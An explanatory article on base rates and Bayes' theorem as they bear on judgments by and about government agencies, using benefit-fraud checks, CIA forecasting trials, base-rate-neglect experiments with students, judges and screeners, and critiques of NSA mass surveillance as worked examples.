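# Base rates and Bayes' theorem in judging what government agencies do

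## What is a base rate, and how does Bayes' theorem use it?

A base rate is how common something is in a given group, before considering evidence about a particular case. If 2 in every 100 people who claim a benefit are cheating, the base rate of fraud among claimants is 2%. Bayes' theorem is a formula for combining the base rate with evidence about one claimant, such as an odd bank record, to get the probability that this claimant is cheating.

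Bayes' theorem applies both when government agencies judge people and when outsiders judge agencies. An agency here means a government body that decides or acts, such as a tax office, a police force or an intelligence service. Agencies judge who is a terrorist, who has hidden income or who has no right to a payment. Outsiders ask whether an intelligence service has singled out a journalist, whether a court that approves nearly all surveillance requests is really examining them, or whether a ministry will act next month. The most common mistake in both kinds of judgment is base-rate neglect, which means giving the base rate less weight than the theorem requires. Psychologists have studied it in experiments since the 1970s.

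### The theorem in two forms

The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before we consider a piece of evidence, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The likelihood ratio is the likelihood divided by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is false.

A prior is a probability about one case, and it need not be a base rate, which is a count from a group. When all anyone knows about a claimant is that she is a claimant, the base rate is the natural prior. When nobody has a count, the prior must come from elsewhere, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* allows for broader considerations, such as whether the hypothesis offers a reasonable causal mechanism. Philosophers disagree about whether a prior of this kind expresses one person's degree of belief or something more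 objective, but the mathematics is the same either way.

The theorem itself takes a few lines to derive. Write H for the hypothesis that a claimant is fraudulent, E for the evidence that a check has flagged the claim, and P(H | E) for the probability of H given E. There are two ways to work out what share of all claimants are both fraudulent and flagged. One can take the fraudulent claimants and find what fraction of them the check flags, or take the flagged claimants and find what fraction of them are fraudulent. Both routes lead to the same people, so P(H) × P(E | H) equals P(E) × P(H | E). Divide both sides by P(E), split P(E) into the flags that fall on guilty and on innocent people, and the result is the probability form of Bayes' theorem:

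P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / [P(H) × P(E | H) + P(not H) × P(E | not H)]

Suppose a benefit office has 10,000 claimants, of whom 2% are fraudulent. It runs a computerised check with a detection rate of 90%, meaning that the check flags 90% of the real offenders, and a false positive rate of 5%, meaning that it also flags 5% of the innocent. The numbers come out like this:

| | Fraudulent | Innocent | Total |
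|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Of the 670 people flagged, 180 are guilty, which is 27%. The formula gives the same answer: 0.02 × 0.9 is 0.018, 0.98 × 0.05 is 0.049, and 0.018 divided by the sum of the two is 0.27. Although the check is fairly good, a person it flags is still probably innocent. There are 49 innocent claimants for every fraudulent one, so the small fraction of innocent people it wrongly flags outnumbers the fraudulent claimants it catches.

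The odds form is quicker, and it keeps the two ingredients apart. Odds are the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 2% prior is odds of 2 to 98. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a flag is the detection rate divided by the false positive rate, or 90% / 5% = 18. Multiplying the prior odds of 2:98 by 18 gives posterior odds of 36:98, which is 36 chances in 134, or 27% again.

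The likelihood ratio of 18 is all that the evidence contributes. A check that flagged 90% of fraudsters but also 90% of honest claimants would have a likelihood ratio of 1, so a flag would not change the odds of fraud. Often there are no figures from which to calculate the ratio, and somebody has to judge it. Jack Zlotnick, a CIA analyst who took part in the agency's trials of the theorem, gives an example in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*. Foreign troops deploy to a border, and the analyst thinks this is twice as likely if war is imminent as if it is not, so the likelihood ratio is 2. In the trials, analysts supplied only the likelihood ratios, and a machine used them to update the odds after each item of evidence. Zlotnick conceded that there was still "no escaping some starting estimate" of the odds.

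The posterior odds after one piece of evidence become the prior odds for the next. If the benefit office ran a second check that was as accurate as the first and independent of it, a claimant who failed both would have odds of guilt of 36:98 times 18, or a probability of about 87%. The checks would not be independent if both used the same faulty payroll file. The same innocent people would then fail both, and the second flag would add little or nothing to the evidence.

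The prior also does not have to be exact. *Inductive Logic* points out that priors are often too vague for a single number and that upper and lower bounds will do. If the office knew only that between 1% and 4% of its claimants were fraudulent, the probability that a flagged person is guilty would lie between 15% and 43%. That range is wide, but it is entirely below one half, and an official deciding whether to stop a payment may not need to know more than that.

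### Two error shares and the inverse error

People often confuse two figures in the table. The false positive rate is the share of innocent people whom the check flags, which is 490 out of 9,800, or 5%. The share of flags that are wrong is 490 out of 670, or 73%. Both fractions count the same 490 people, but the first divides them by everyone who is innocent and the second by everyone who is flagged. An agency can therefore truthfully say that its system wrongly flags just one innocent person in twenty, even though nearly three in four of the people it flags have done nothing wrong.

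The share of flags that are wrong can change when the check moves to another population, even if the false positive rate stays the same. In an office where 20% of claimants are fraudulent, a check that works as well as before still has a false positive rate of 5%. But it now flags 1,800 guilty people and 400 innocent ones, so the share of flags that are wrong drops to 18%. An agency therefore can't work out what share of its own flags will be mistaken from a vendor's accuracy figures alone, even if they are correct, because it also needs its own base rate.

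The inverse error is mistaking the probability of A given B for the probability of B given A. In the benefit office example, this means assuming that because the check catches 90% of fraudsters, a person it flags is 90% likely to be a fraudster, when the true figure is 27%. A variant is to assume that a flagged person is 95% likely to be guilty because the false positive rate, the share of innocent people flagged, is only 5%. Mortality figures show how far apart the two probabilities can be, even where no test is involved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) uses the example of Americans alive on 1 January 2000. People aged 75 or more made up 57% of those who died over the year, but only 8.2% of people in that age group died. The difference is easy to see when both numbers are given, but in practice people usually have only one of them.

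Trained professionals make the error too. The psychologists Meehl and Rosen (1955) wrote about the tests clinicians use to classify patients, and by base rates they meant actuarial tables of past experience. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, they noticed that their colleagues tended to treat the probability of a sign given a diagnosis as the probability of the diagnosis given the sign. Anyone who does that leaves the base rate out of the calculation without noticing. Meehl and Rosen also complained that reports on such tests almost never stated base rates, so clinicians who wanted to calculate the probability of a diagnosis correctly could not.

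The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes' Theorem* uses a drug test to show why neglecting the base rate feels natural. In a population where 3% use heroin, a test correctly identifies 95% of users and 90% of non-users. A positive result raises the probability that a randomly chosen person is a user from 3% to 22.7%, more than sevenfold. The result is strong evidence in the sense that it raises the probability a lot, but the person is still probably not a user. People who neglect the base rate confuse the size of the increase with the resulting probability. In the benefit office, too, a flag is a serious matter even though it probably doesn't mean fraud.

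### Who could know the base rate?

In the invented office the base rate came free. How hard it is to get in life depends on who is judging whom.

When an agency judges a person, the base rate is the share of offenders among the people it deals with. The agency is well placed to find this rate because it can open the files, but its ordinary work won't reveal it. The benefit office would investigate its 670 flags and find 180 frauds, but it would never see the 20 fraudulent claimants whom the check missed, and without them it can't know its base rate or its detection rate. It can find both by examining a sample of all claims, suspicious or not. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits to about 24.3 million people, has a specialist team that checks a sample of claims for accuracy. DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) puts fraud at 2.2% of spending.

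That is close to the 2% in the example, but it is a share of money. The share of claimants who commit fraud could be higher if the typical fraud is small, or lower if it is large. DWP also counts a case as fraud where its checkers only suspect fraudulent intent, so the figure depends partly on their judgment. Fraud rates also differ widely between benefits. Fraud took 6.8% of spending on Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes or out of work, and rounded to zero on the State Pension. An official judging a flagged pensioner would go badly wrong by starting from 2.2%. DWP's extensive sampling still has gaps. The National Audit Office's *DWP Report on Accounts 2025-26* (2026) records that sampling covered 91% of benefit spending, and that for benefits it has never measured DWP assumes a rate, typically that of a similar benefit.

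An outsider judging an agency's past act is in a much weaker position. Suppose a reporter thinks an intelligence service is monitoring her phone because the battery has started to run down by noon. The base rate she needs is the share of people in her position whom the service monitors. The service could work this out, but she can't, and it has good reason not to help her. Some totals are public. In April 2026, the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, or ODNI (2026), released its thirteenth annual set of statistics on the intelligence agencies' use of their surveillance powers. But dividing a national total by the population gives the base rate for a randomly chosen resident, not for a reporter who covers the intelligence services. She would also struggle to estimate the likelihood ratio, because she would need to know how often monitoring drains a battery this quickly and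 how often the same thing happens without monitoring, for example because the battery is old.

When forecasting an agency's next act, there may be no past cases to count. In the summer of 1967, the CIA's Office of Current Intelligence used Bayes' theorem to replay the months before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, estimating how likely it was that the Soviet Union would soon ship strategic missiles to Cuba. According to Zlotnick's account of the exercise in *A Theorem for Prediction*, Moscow had never before shipped such missiles to any foreign country. Taken literally, that record gives a base rate of zero, and zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero, so no evidence could have raised the estimate. The team instead assumed starting odds of 1 to 10. The evidence of 1962 then raised the odds to 1 to 3 by mid-September and 1 to 1 by the first week of October.

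So the evidence had multiplied the odds by ten. If the team had started from 1 to 100, which the record would have supported just as well, the same evidence would have left the odds in October at 1 to 10, a probability of 9% instead of 50%. Even the Kremlin's secret files, which might have revealed the plan, would not have settled which starting odds were right, because they could not have contained a frequency for something that had never happened. A forecaster could count something broader, such as all the advanced weapons that Moscow had supplied to allies, but then the answer would depend on the reference class, the group of cases the forecaster chose to count. Zlotnick suggested that where evidence is scarce, perhaps the analyst should report only how far it has shifted the odds.

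These difficulties don't count against the theorem itself, which nobody disputes. In *Bayes' Theorem in the 21st Century*, the statistician Bradley Efron (2013) calls Bayes' original paper "impeccable" and blames the trouble since then on people who applied the theorem without genuine prior information. He describes a couple who learned from a sonogram that they were expecting twin boys and wondered whether the twins were identical. A third of twins are identical, so the prior odds are 1 to 2. Two boys are twice as likely if the twins are identical than if they are fraternal, so the posterior odds are even. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace would have treated every possible value of the one-third figure as equally likely if he hadn't known it, and would have concluded from the same sonogram that the probability of identical twins was two thirds.

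Efron writes that statisticians have argued for 250 years about whether anyone may legitimately fill the gap as Laplace did. He uses the theorem freely where real prior information exists and otherwise checks its results by other methods. A benefit office that samples its claims has such information, but the reporter with the failing battery does not, and the analysts of 1967 had to make up their starting odds.

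## Do people, including officials, neglect base rates?

People often give a base rate too little weight, even when they are told what it is. In most of the experiments below, the question included the base rate, but some participants ignored it and others gave it only partial weight, depending a good deal on how the experimenter presented the problem. Most participants were students. The evidence about judges, intelligence analysts and other officials is thinner, and several studies of officials' statistical reasoning looked for errors other than base-rate neglect.

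### Engineers, taxis and medical tests

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published the first controlled experiment on this question in 1973. They gave people a description of Jack, a careful and conservative man of 45 who takes no interest in politics and spends his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. They then asked for the probability that Jack was an engineer rather than a lawyer. One group read that the description was drawn at random from a set of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, while the other read that the set had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers.

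The experiment can test whether people use base rates even though nobody knows how strongly a taste for mathematical puzzles points to engineering. Whatever likelihood ratio people assign to Jack's hobbies should be the same in both groups, so their answers should differ only because of the prior odds. The prior odds that Jack is an engineer are 70/30 in one group and 30/70 in the other, which differ by a factor of 5.4. *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) reports that the average probability people gave that Jack and four similar characters were engineers was 55% in the group with mostly engineers and 50% in the group with mostly lawyers, a difference in odds of a factor of 1.2.

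The vividness of Jack's description can't fully explain why people neglect the base rate, because they also neglect it in the cab problem, where all the information is numerical. In a certain city, 85% of the cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. A cab hits someone at night and drives off, and a witness identifies it as Green. A court tests the witness in night-time conditions and finds that she identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. The prior odds that the cab was Green are 15 to 85 and the likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4, so the posterior odds are 12 to 17, a probability of 41%.

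*The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (Bar-Hillel, 1977) reports a long series of tests built around the cab problem. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency funded the work, which starts from the observation that military decisions rely heavily on intuition. Across three studies, 147 people answered the problem, and both the median and the most common answer were 80%, the witness's accuracy. In the sample that Bar-Hillel describes in detail, 36% of people relied on the witness's accuracy alone, and only about 10% came close to 41%, the answer Bayes' theorem gives.

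People who answer 80% make the inverse error. They give the share of Green cabs that the witness calls Green instead of the share of cabs she calls Green that are Green. Out of 100 cabs, she would correctly call 12 of the 15 Green ones Green and mistakenly call 17 of the 85 Blue ones Green, so 17 of the 29 cabs she calls Green would be Blue.

Researchers tried to remove the effect by giving the witness's evidence before the base rate, swapping the colours, changing the witness's accuracy, asking for the probability that she was wrong and, in one version, replacing the numbers with phrases such as "most of the cabs". About 350 people saw at least one variation, and the typical answer still relied on the witness alone. The effect also appears in a problem without a witness. Bar-Hillel told 37 people that 80% of adults aged 25 to 35 are married and 20% are single, and that suicide is three times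 as common among single people. She then asked how many of 100 suicides in this age group were single. The odds are 20/80 times 3, or 3 to 4, so the answer is about 43. More than two in five participants said 75, which would be right if there were as many single people as married ones. Only six answers fell between 30 and 50.

Doctors also neglect base rates. In 1978 Ward Casscells and two colleagues asked doctors and medical students how likely it is that someone who tests positive for a disease has it, if the disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and the test has a false positive rate of 5%. Even if the test never misses a case, testing 1,000 people would produce one true positive and about 50 false ones, so the answer is roughly 2%. Fewer than one in five got it right. The most common answer was 95%, a variant of the inverse error.

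Evidence about an individual can make people's judgments less accurate. Benjamin and colleagues cite a 1997 experiment in which school psychologists assessed learning disability in realistic invented cases. When they received screening scores as well as the base rate, they became more confident but less accurate. Bar-Hillel gives an example from 1955, in which people predicted how strangers from a familiar population would fill in a questionnaire. Their predictions got worse after they had watched the strangers for a while. She tentatively suggests that they had first relied on what they knew about the population, then set it aside in favor of the less informative observations. A caseworker who meets a claimant after reading the statistics could make the same mistake.

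### How much depends on the task?

Bar-Hillel argued that people ignore the base rate because they think it is irrelevant, not because they can't combine two numbers. An experiment by Lyon and Slovic supports her. They gave participants arguments that only the base rate matters in the cab problem, that only the witness matters, and that both matter. Half chose the argument for the witness alone, even though the correct argument, that both matter, was one of the options. In another study, the experimenter left the base rate out of a similar problem, and participants showed no sign of noticing that they lacked information they needed.

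Bar-Hillel found that people use a base rate when they can interpret it as a cause, as we would expect if they use base rates that seem relevant to the case. The number of Blue cabs in a city seems to be just a fact about the city. If participants instead learned that Blue drivers cause most of the city's accidents, they might infer that Blue drivers are careless and see the figure as relevant to this accident, even though the arithmetic could be identical in both versions.

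In a 1996 review, Jonathan Koehler concluded that people almost always use base rates to some extent, and that how far they underuse them varies with how the experimenter asks. In a 1990 repeat of the Jack experiment, for example, the order of the information made a difference. Participants who read the base rate first put the probability that Jack was an engineer at 53% on average, whether engineers made up 30% or 70% of the set. Those who read the description first averaged 39% and 57%. Their odds differed by a factor of about 2, where ignoring the base rate would give a factor of 1 and Bayes' theorem gives 5.4. In other experiments, participants' answers came closer to Bayes' theorem when they watched the random draw or performed it themselves than when they only read about it. When the problem was about soccer, a subject where they were used to revising probabilities, their answers were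 indistinguishable from the theorem's.

The best-known remedy is to replace percentages with counts. Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage argued in the 1990s that this improves people's reasoning without any instruction. The counts they proposed, called natural frequencies, already include the base rate, as do the table of 10,000 claimants and the 12 Green and 17 Blue cabs above. Someone given the cab counts only has to divide 12 by the total of 29, and can't forget to multiply by the base rate because that step is already done. Benjamin and colleagues report that Koehler's review and a later one by Barbey and Sloman both concluded that frequencies reduce base-rate neglect but don't eliminate it. An agency could easily apply this by telling its investigators that 180 of the last 670 flags were frauds, instead of giving them a detection rate.

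Extensive practice with explicit feedback also reduces base-rate neglect but doesn't eliminate it. Paying people for accuracy doesn't eliminate it either. In market experiments with real money, participants neglected base rates in an abstract task, and did so significantly more in a task with a story. Researchers also found a large amount of neglect in a representative sample of the German population, so the problem isn't limited to students. Law students given the cab problem did about as badly as other undergraduates.

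Some philosophers and psychologists doubt that all of this is error. Levi (1996), in *Fallacy and controversy about base rates*, objected that even Koehler's balanced review blurred the difference between a base rate that people must adopt as their probability and one that they may adopt. In the cab problem, for example, the 85% describes all the cabs in the city, but the hit-and-run driver came from some narrower group, such as cabs on the road that night or cabs whose drivers flee accidents. A participant who distrusts the 85% for that reason is not obviously irrational. She still needs some prior, though, and 80% is the right answer only if Green and Blue cabs were equally likely beforehand to be involved, which nothing in the problem suggests. The objection also has little force against the Jack experiment, where the description was drawn at random from a set of known composition.

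*Are base rates a natural category of information?* (1996) objects more broadly that it may be unclear what the fallacy is outside the laboratory. In experiments, information arrives already sorted into a base rate and evidence about the individual, and people judge in two steps, but real settings may not work this way. The objection seems right about a caseworker who picks up impressions over months of interviews. It seems less right about a computerised check that flags a claimant in a population whose fraud rate the office has measured, because there the information is sorted as cleanly as in an experiment.

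### A model with a discounted prior

Since most people neither ignore the base rate nor use it fully, researchers describe the neglect with a number. The model that Benjamin and colleagues use keeps the odds form of Bayes' theorem but raises the prior odds to a power α between 0 and 1:

judged odds = (prior odds)^α × likelihood ratio

When α is 1, this formula is Bayes' theorem. When α is 0, the prior odds become 1, so the person reasons as if both hypotheses had started out equally likely. When α is between 0 and 1, the prior shifts the person's judgment in the right direction, but by too little.

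Benjamin estimated α from 14 papers in which people saw one sample of evidence, such as a handful of balls drawn from one of two urns, and judged where it came from. The average was 0.61, with a standard error of 0.07. It was lower, at 0.43, in the six papers that paid people for accuracy, which is another reason to doubt that a lack of motivation is the problem.

The flagged claimant from the benefit office has prior odds of 2 to 98, or 0.020, and a likelihood ratio of 18. Raising the true prior odds to the power 0.61 increases them to about 0.093. Multiplying that by 18 gives judged odds of 1.68, or a probability of 63%. The table shows the results for other weights.

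| Weight on the prior (α) | Judged probability that the flagged claimant is guilty |
|---|---|
| 1 (Bayes' theorem) | 27% |
| 0.61 (average estimate) | 63% |
| 0.43 (experiments with payment) | 77% |
| 0 (complete neglect) | 95% |

So an official who gave the base rate a typical weight would think the claimant probably guilty when she is probably innocent. This extrapolates from urns to claimants and assumes that the official gives the evidence full weight, which people often don't. In eight experiments where evidence arrived in stages, people gave the prior an average weight of 0.88 and the evidence an average weight of 0.53. With both weights, the judged probability in the example is 13%, which is too low. Whether an official overrates or underrates a flag depends on whether they discount the base rate or the evidence more.

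Most demonstrations of the neglect use a low base rate. Griffin and Tversky (1992) varied it from 10% to 90%, which makes both discounts visible. They told participants about a coin that, when spun, was biased either 60% towards heads or 60% towards tails, gave the prior probability that it favoured heads, and reported the result of ten spins. These are some of the median answers:

| Prior probability that the coin favours heads | Heads in 10 spins | Correct answer | Median answer |
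|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 10% | 23% |
| 10% | 7 | 36% | 60% |
| 50% | 7 | 84% | 70% |
| 90% | 5 | 90% | 60% |
| 90% | 7 | 98% | 85% |

With a prior of 50% there is no base rate to neglect, so the shortfall from 84% to 70% comes from underrating the evidence. Five heads in ten is no evidence either way, so the fall from 90% to 60% comes from discounting the prior. In the last row, participants started from 90% and became less confident after seeing evidence in favour of heads. The model implies this when the evidence is weak and the prior strong, because discounting the prior lowers confidence more than the evidence raises it. Base-rate neglect makes people jump to conclusions in the textbook cases, where the evidence contradicts the prior, but it makes them too unsure in the more common case where the two agree.

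The model has other odd consequences. If people discount their whole current belief each time something new arrives, old evidence loses weight. At a weight of 0.88 per step, an item has about 28% of its original force after ten more items. The CIA's trials of Bayes' theorem avoided this by having a machine do the multiplication. The answer also depends on how a person divides up the possibilities. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that an agency acted out of malice, and then hears something irrelevant. With an α of 0.61, her probability of malice stays at 50%. If she instead splits the innocent explanation into two equally likely ones, say a clerical mistake and a routine procedure, the same irrelevant news lowers it to 43%. Bayes' theorem gives 50% either way.

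### Irrelevant details and common signs

In the spinning coin experiment, worthless evidence made people's judgments worse. Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) studied this more closely in *Fooling Yourself*, using a story about thefts in a small town and two suspects. Participants reported how likely each suspect was to be guilty, reported again after each clue, and earned money for accuracy. Some clues pointed to one suspect. Others described the investigation without naming either man and were equally likely whichever man was guilty. Participants knew these probabilities, so a Bayesian would have ignored the clues that named neither man.

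Many participants went back to exactly 50% after an irrelevant clue, even when the earlier evidence strongly favoured one suspect. In the model, this means giving zero weight to everything they had learned. The researchers classified 37% of participants as resetting in this way. The figure was 22% when the same problem involved urns and coloured balls, and 9% when the story stayed the same but a plain message that there was no new information replaced the irrelevant clues. The resetting therefore came mainly from details that looked like clues, rather than from the story itself. Older findings are mixed. A 1977 urn experiment found that neutral evidence moved people towards 50%, while another from 2004 found that people largely ignored it when they revised their beliefs step by step.

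Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, argues that people can also neglect a second frequency, how common the evidence itself is, which is P(E) in the probability form of the theorem. Imagine two warning signs on benefit claims. The first appears on 8 claims, of which 6 are fraudulent, and the second on 24 claims, of which 18 are fraudulent. A claim with either sign has a 75% chance of being fraudulent. But an investigator who goes by how often she has seen each sign and fraud together will remember 18 cases against 6 and think the second sign is much stronger, because she has not divided by how often each sign appears.

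Psychologists have known a version of this since around 1980 as the cue-density effect. In a 2011 experiment that Shavit describes, the outcome followed a frequent cue 59% of the time and a rare cue 81% of the time. People who saw the frequent cue nevertheless gave the higher predictions. Shavit's contribution is to put both kinds of neglect into one equation:

judged strength = log P(E | H) + a × log P(H) − b × log P(E)

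If a and b are both 1, this is the logarithm of the correct posterior. An a below 1 is ordinary base-rate neglect, and a b below 1 is neglect of the cue's frequency. The new prediction is that a and b are separate, so a person could get one right and the other wrong. This is untested, but Shavit describes an experiment that would test it.

Even if the prediction is correct, neglecting P(E) would affect only some decisions. When an official weighs fraud against honesty for a single claimant, P(E) is the same for both hypotheses and cancels, which is why it doesn't appear in the odds form of Bayes' theorem. The neglect would matter when officials compare signs with one another, for instance when they choose warning signs for a checklist.

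### Judges, analysts and screeners

*Inside the Judicial Mind* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2001) reports the most direct test on people who decide for a government, in this case 167 federal magistrate judges in the United States. In one problem, a barrel breaks loose at a warehouse and injures a passer-by. Workers secure a barrel negligently 1 time in 1,000. A badly secured barrel breaks loose 90% of the time and a well secured one 1% of the time. The judges chose among four ranges for the probability that negligence caused the accident. The prior odds are 1 to 999 and the likelihood ratio is 90, so the probability is 8.3%. About 40% of the judges correctly chose the lowest range, 0–25%, and about 40% chose the highest, 76–100%.

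The judges did better than the doctors in the 1978 study, fewer than a fifth of whom were right, and Guthrie and colleagues concluded that judges are somewhat less prone to the inverse error than lay people. But the comparison with doctors makes the judges' reasoning look better than it was, because a judge who guessed at random among the four ranges would be right a quarter of the time. A judge who ignored the accident and considered only that negligence happens once in 1,000 times would also choose the correct range, the lowest. The 40% who chose 76–100% are harder to explain away, because the inverse error leads to that range.

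The result doesn't seem limited to magistrates. ABA Journal's *‘Cognitive Traps’ Ensnare Judges Taking Instant Survey* reports that judges and lawyers at an American Bar Association meeting did badly on a barrel problem in an informal poll. Bar-Hillel notes that courts have typically been reluctant to admit base rates as evidence and have often ruled them irrelevant. She thinks they did so sometimes for good reasons and sometimes because of the base-rate fallacy.

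Other studies of officials are less informative about base rates. Viscusi's *How Do Judges Think About Risk?* found that almost 100 judges avoided many of the errors that jurors make but still made mistakes, particularly about small probabilities of large losses. The study concerns beliefs about risk and doesn't show how judges combine a base rate with evidence. The three researchers who devised the barrel test later studied administrative law judges, who typically hear disputes inside or on behalf of agencies. They tested for six errors, which didn't include base-rate neglect, and found that an irrelevant number could sway these judges badly. In an invented discrimination case, the median award was $6,250, but it was $50,000 when the victim mentioned in passing a television case with an award of $415,300. Asking judges to explain their award for a reviewer did little to reduce the effect.

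In an experiment, 211 elected local councillors in the Netherlands made the conjunction error in two out of three scenarios, rating a combination of two things as more likely than one of the two alone. Like base-rate neglect, this error can come from judging by resemblance, but a person can make one error without the other, so we can't tell from this experiment how much weight the councillors would give a base rate.

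Some evidence suggests that training helps intelligence analysts. In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, Mandel (2015) gave 43 analysts comparable sets of problems before and after brief instruction in how to lay out and combine the information. Afterwards, their probabilities agreed better with Bayes' theorem, and they more consistently chose the category they had rated more likely. The second test came immediately after the instruction, so the study doesn't show whether the improvement would last or carry over to their work. Agreement with the theorem also depends on more than the base rate, so the improvement doesn't measure base-rate neglect alone.

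Security screeners have a different problem with rare events. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues had people search images in a task that resembled X-ray screening of luggage. Searchers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when fewer than 1% did. This is called the prevalence effect, and it also occurs among professionals. Trained airport screeners missed more threats when threats were rare. Staff at a breast cancer screening facility made more than twice as many errors on a set of images mixed into their normal workflow as on the same images in a test where cancer was common.

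Base-rate neglect is an error in drawing conclusions from evidence. People also search for evidence less well when what they are looking for is rare, which is called the prevalence effect. Those who seldom find anything stop looking sooner and become more willing to say that nothing is there. Telling them how likely a target is doesn't help, but a period of frequent targets with good feedback reduces misses for a while afterwards.

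A human searcher's detection rate changes with the base rate, which makes Bayes' theorem harder to apply. The calculation for the benefit office treated the detection rate as fixed, which is reasonable for a computer program with a fixed threshold. But an agency that tested its screeners on bags of which half contained a weapon might measure a detection rate of 93%, and then get 70% at a checkpoint where weapons are very rare. The false positive rate probably falls too, because a searcher who is less inclined to report a weapon will also stop fewer harmless bags. So when a screener does stop a bag, that may be stronger evidence of a weapon than the test suggested, even though more weapons get through.

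### When the public judges an agency

Cab problems supply a base rate and a likelihood ratio, but a citizen judging an agency usually has neither. Without a base rate, nobody can say how much she has neglected it. But people probably discount their other prior beliefs too. In experiments where evidence arrives in stages, they discount what they themselves believed a moment earlier, and Benjamin and colleagues take this as support for applying the model to prior beliefs of any kind.

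Suppose a citizen is 95% sure that the tax office chooses whom to audit without political motives. She then reads that it has audited an opposition politician. If such an audit is equally likely whether or not the office is biased, she should remain 95% sure, but with an α of 0.61 she drops to 86%. Another citizen who was 95% sure that the office was biased would also drop to 86%, and so trust it more. Discounting therefore doesn't inherently favour or disfavour agencies, and on evidence like this it would move everyone towards 50%.

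Experiments on base-rate neglect may not predict how people judge a tax office, because they may have voted for the government that runs it, whereas they have no stake in the colour of a cab. People also tend to misread evidence as support for what they already believe, which pushes in the opposite direction from neglecting base rates. The experiments don't show which tendency is stronger in such a case. Bar-Hillel's point that people ignore base rates they consider irrelevant seems more likely to carry over. Someone reading about one audit will see thousands of ordinary audits as irrelevant, much as people did with the fleet of Blue cabs, although she would need to know about them to tell whether this one was unusual.

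Agencies could also take advantage of these habits. In a theoretical model, Benjamin and colleagues show that a persuader who likes what an audience already believes may do best to hold back even favourable evidence, because any news leads the audience to discount its existing belief. An agency that people already distrust has the opposite incentive. Albertazzi and colleagues point out that someone facing an unfavourable truth can delay the audience's conclusion by releasing accurate but irrelevant details. Checking only for false statements would not detect this tactic.

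## Can mass surveillance find very rare offenders?

The invented benefit office was looking for something that 2 claimants in 100 do, but an intelligence service hunting terrorists may be looking for one person in several hundred thousand. With a base rate that low, even a system with a tiny false positive rate will flag far more innocent people than terrorists. Some critics have concluded from this that mass surveillance can't find terrorists at all.

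### Rudmin's calculation

Floyd Rudmin (2006), in *The Politics of Paranoia and Intimidation*, made this argument about the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts electronic communications. Rudmin, a professor of psychology at the University of Tromsø in Norway, took the NSA to be monitoring the calls and emails of all 300 million Americans. He supposed that 1,000 of them were terrorists, which he thought was probably too many. He gave the system a detection rate of 40% and a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000. It would then flag 400 terrorists and about 30,000 innocent people, so the probability that a flagged person was a terrorist would be 1.3%. He also tried kinder assumptions:

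| Detection rate | False positive rate | Terrorists flagged | Innocent people flagged | Probability that a flagged person is a terrorist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 in 10,000 | 400 | 30,000 | 1.3% |
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 700 | 30,000 | 2.3% |
| 90% | 1 in 100,000 | 900 | 3,000 | 23% |

Rudmin considered even the probability in the last row too low, since he held that it should be very near 1. He argued that effective mass surveillance is "logically impossible" because terrorists are so rare and no system is free of error. In July 2006 the security technologist Bruce Schneier reproduced the calculation in a blog post, *Terrorists, Data Mining, and the Base Rate Fallacy*, and endorsed its conclusion that the NSA's system was useless for finding terrorists.

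The formula gives a much higher probability that a flag is correct when the target is common. Rudmin cited a poll in which 30% of voters wanted President Bush impeached. A system that detected 90% of these people and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would be right about 97% of those it flagged. He suggested that, since the NSA surely knew Bayes' theorem, its real purpose might be political espionage. But that follows only if the NSA would treat a flag as a final verdict. An agency looking for terrorists could use the same system to choose people to investigate further.

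Schneier's *We're Giving Up Privacy and Getting Little in Return* calculates the false alarms from a system that checks events such as calls, emails and purchases instead of people. It assumes a trillion events a year, ten of which point to a real plot. With a false positive rate of 1 in 100, the system raises a billion false alarms for each real plot, and 27 million a day. Schneier called this system unrealistically accurate, but its false positive rate is 100 times Rudmin's, and he applied it to each event separately, so the average American would set off the alarm more than 30 times a year. Nobody would build a system that way if they could combine a person's events into a single score, so the billion false alarms are due more to scoring events separately than to surveillance itself.

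### What is a flag worth?

Rudmin's arithmetic is correct, but he assumed both of his error rates. In *NASA versus Bayes*, Jack, a correspondent on a physics mailing list, complained that the argument rested on no data and did not specify how accurate a system had to be to count as "effective". The complaint is fair, although the NSA's secrecy left a critic little choice but to assume something.

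Rudmin also wrote that a probability of 50% is the same as flipping a coin. Several of Schneier's readers saw the error. If the NSA flipped a coin for every American, about 150 million people would get heads, and the share of terrorists among them would still be 1 in 300,000. A list on which half the people were terrorists would therefore be far better than guessing.

The odds form of the theorem shows how strong the evidence from a flag is. The prior odds are 1 to 299,999, and the likelihood ratio is 40% divided by 0.01%, or 4,000. Multiplying the two gives odds of about 1 to 75. As with the heroin test, the evidence is strong, but the person is still probably innocent. An investigator looking for terrorists would much rather start with the 30,400 flagged people than with all 300 million.

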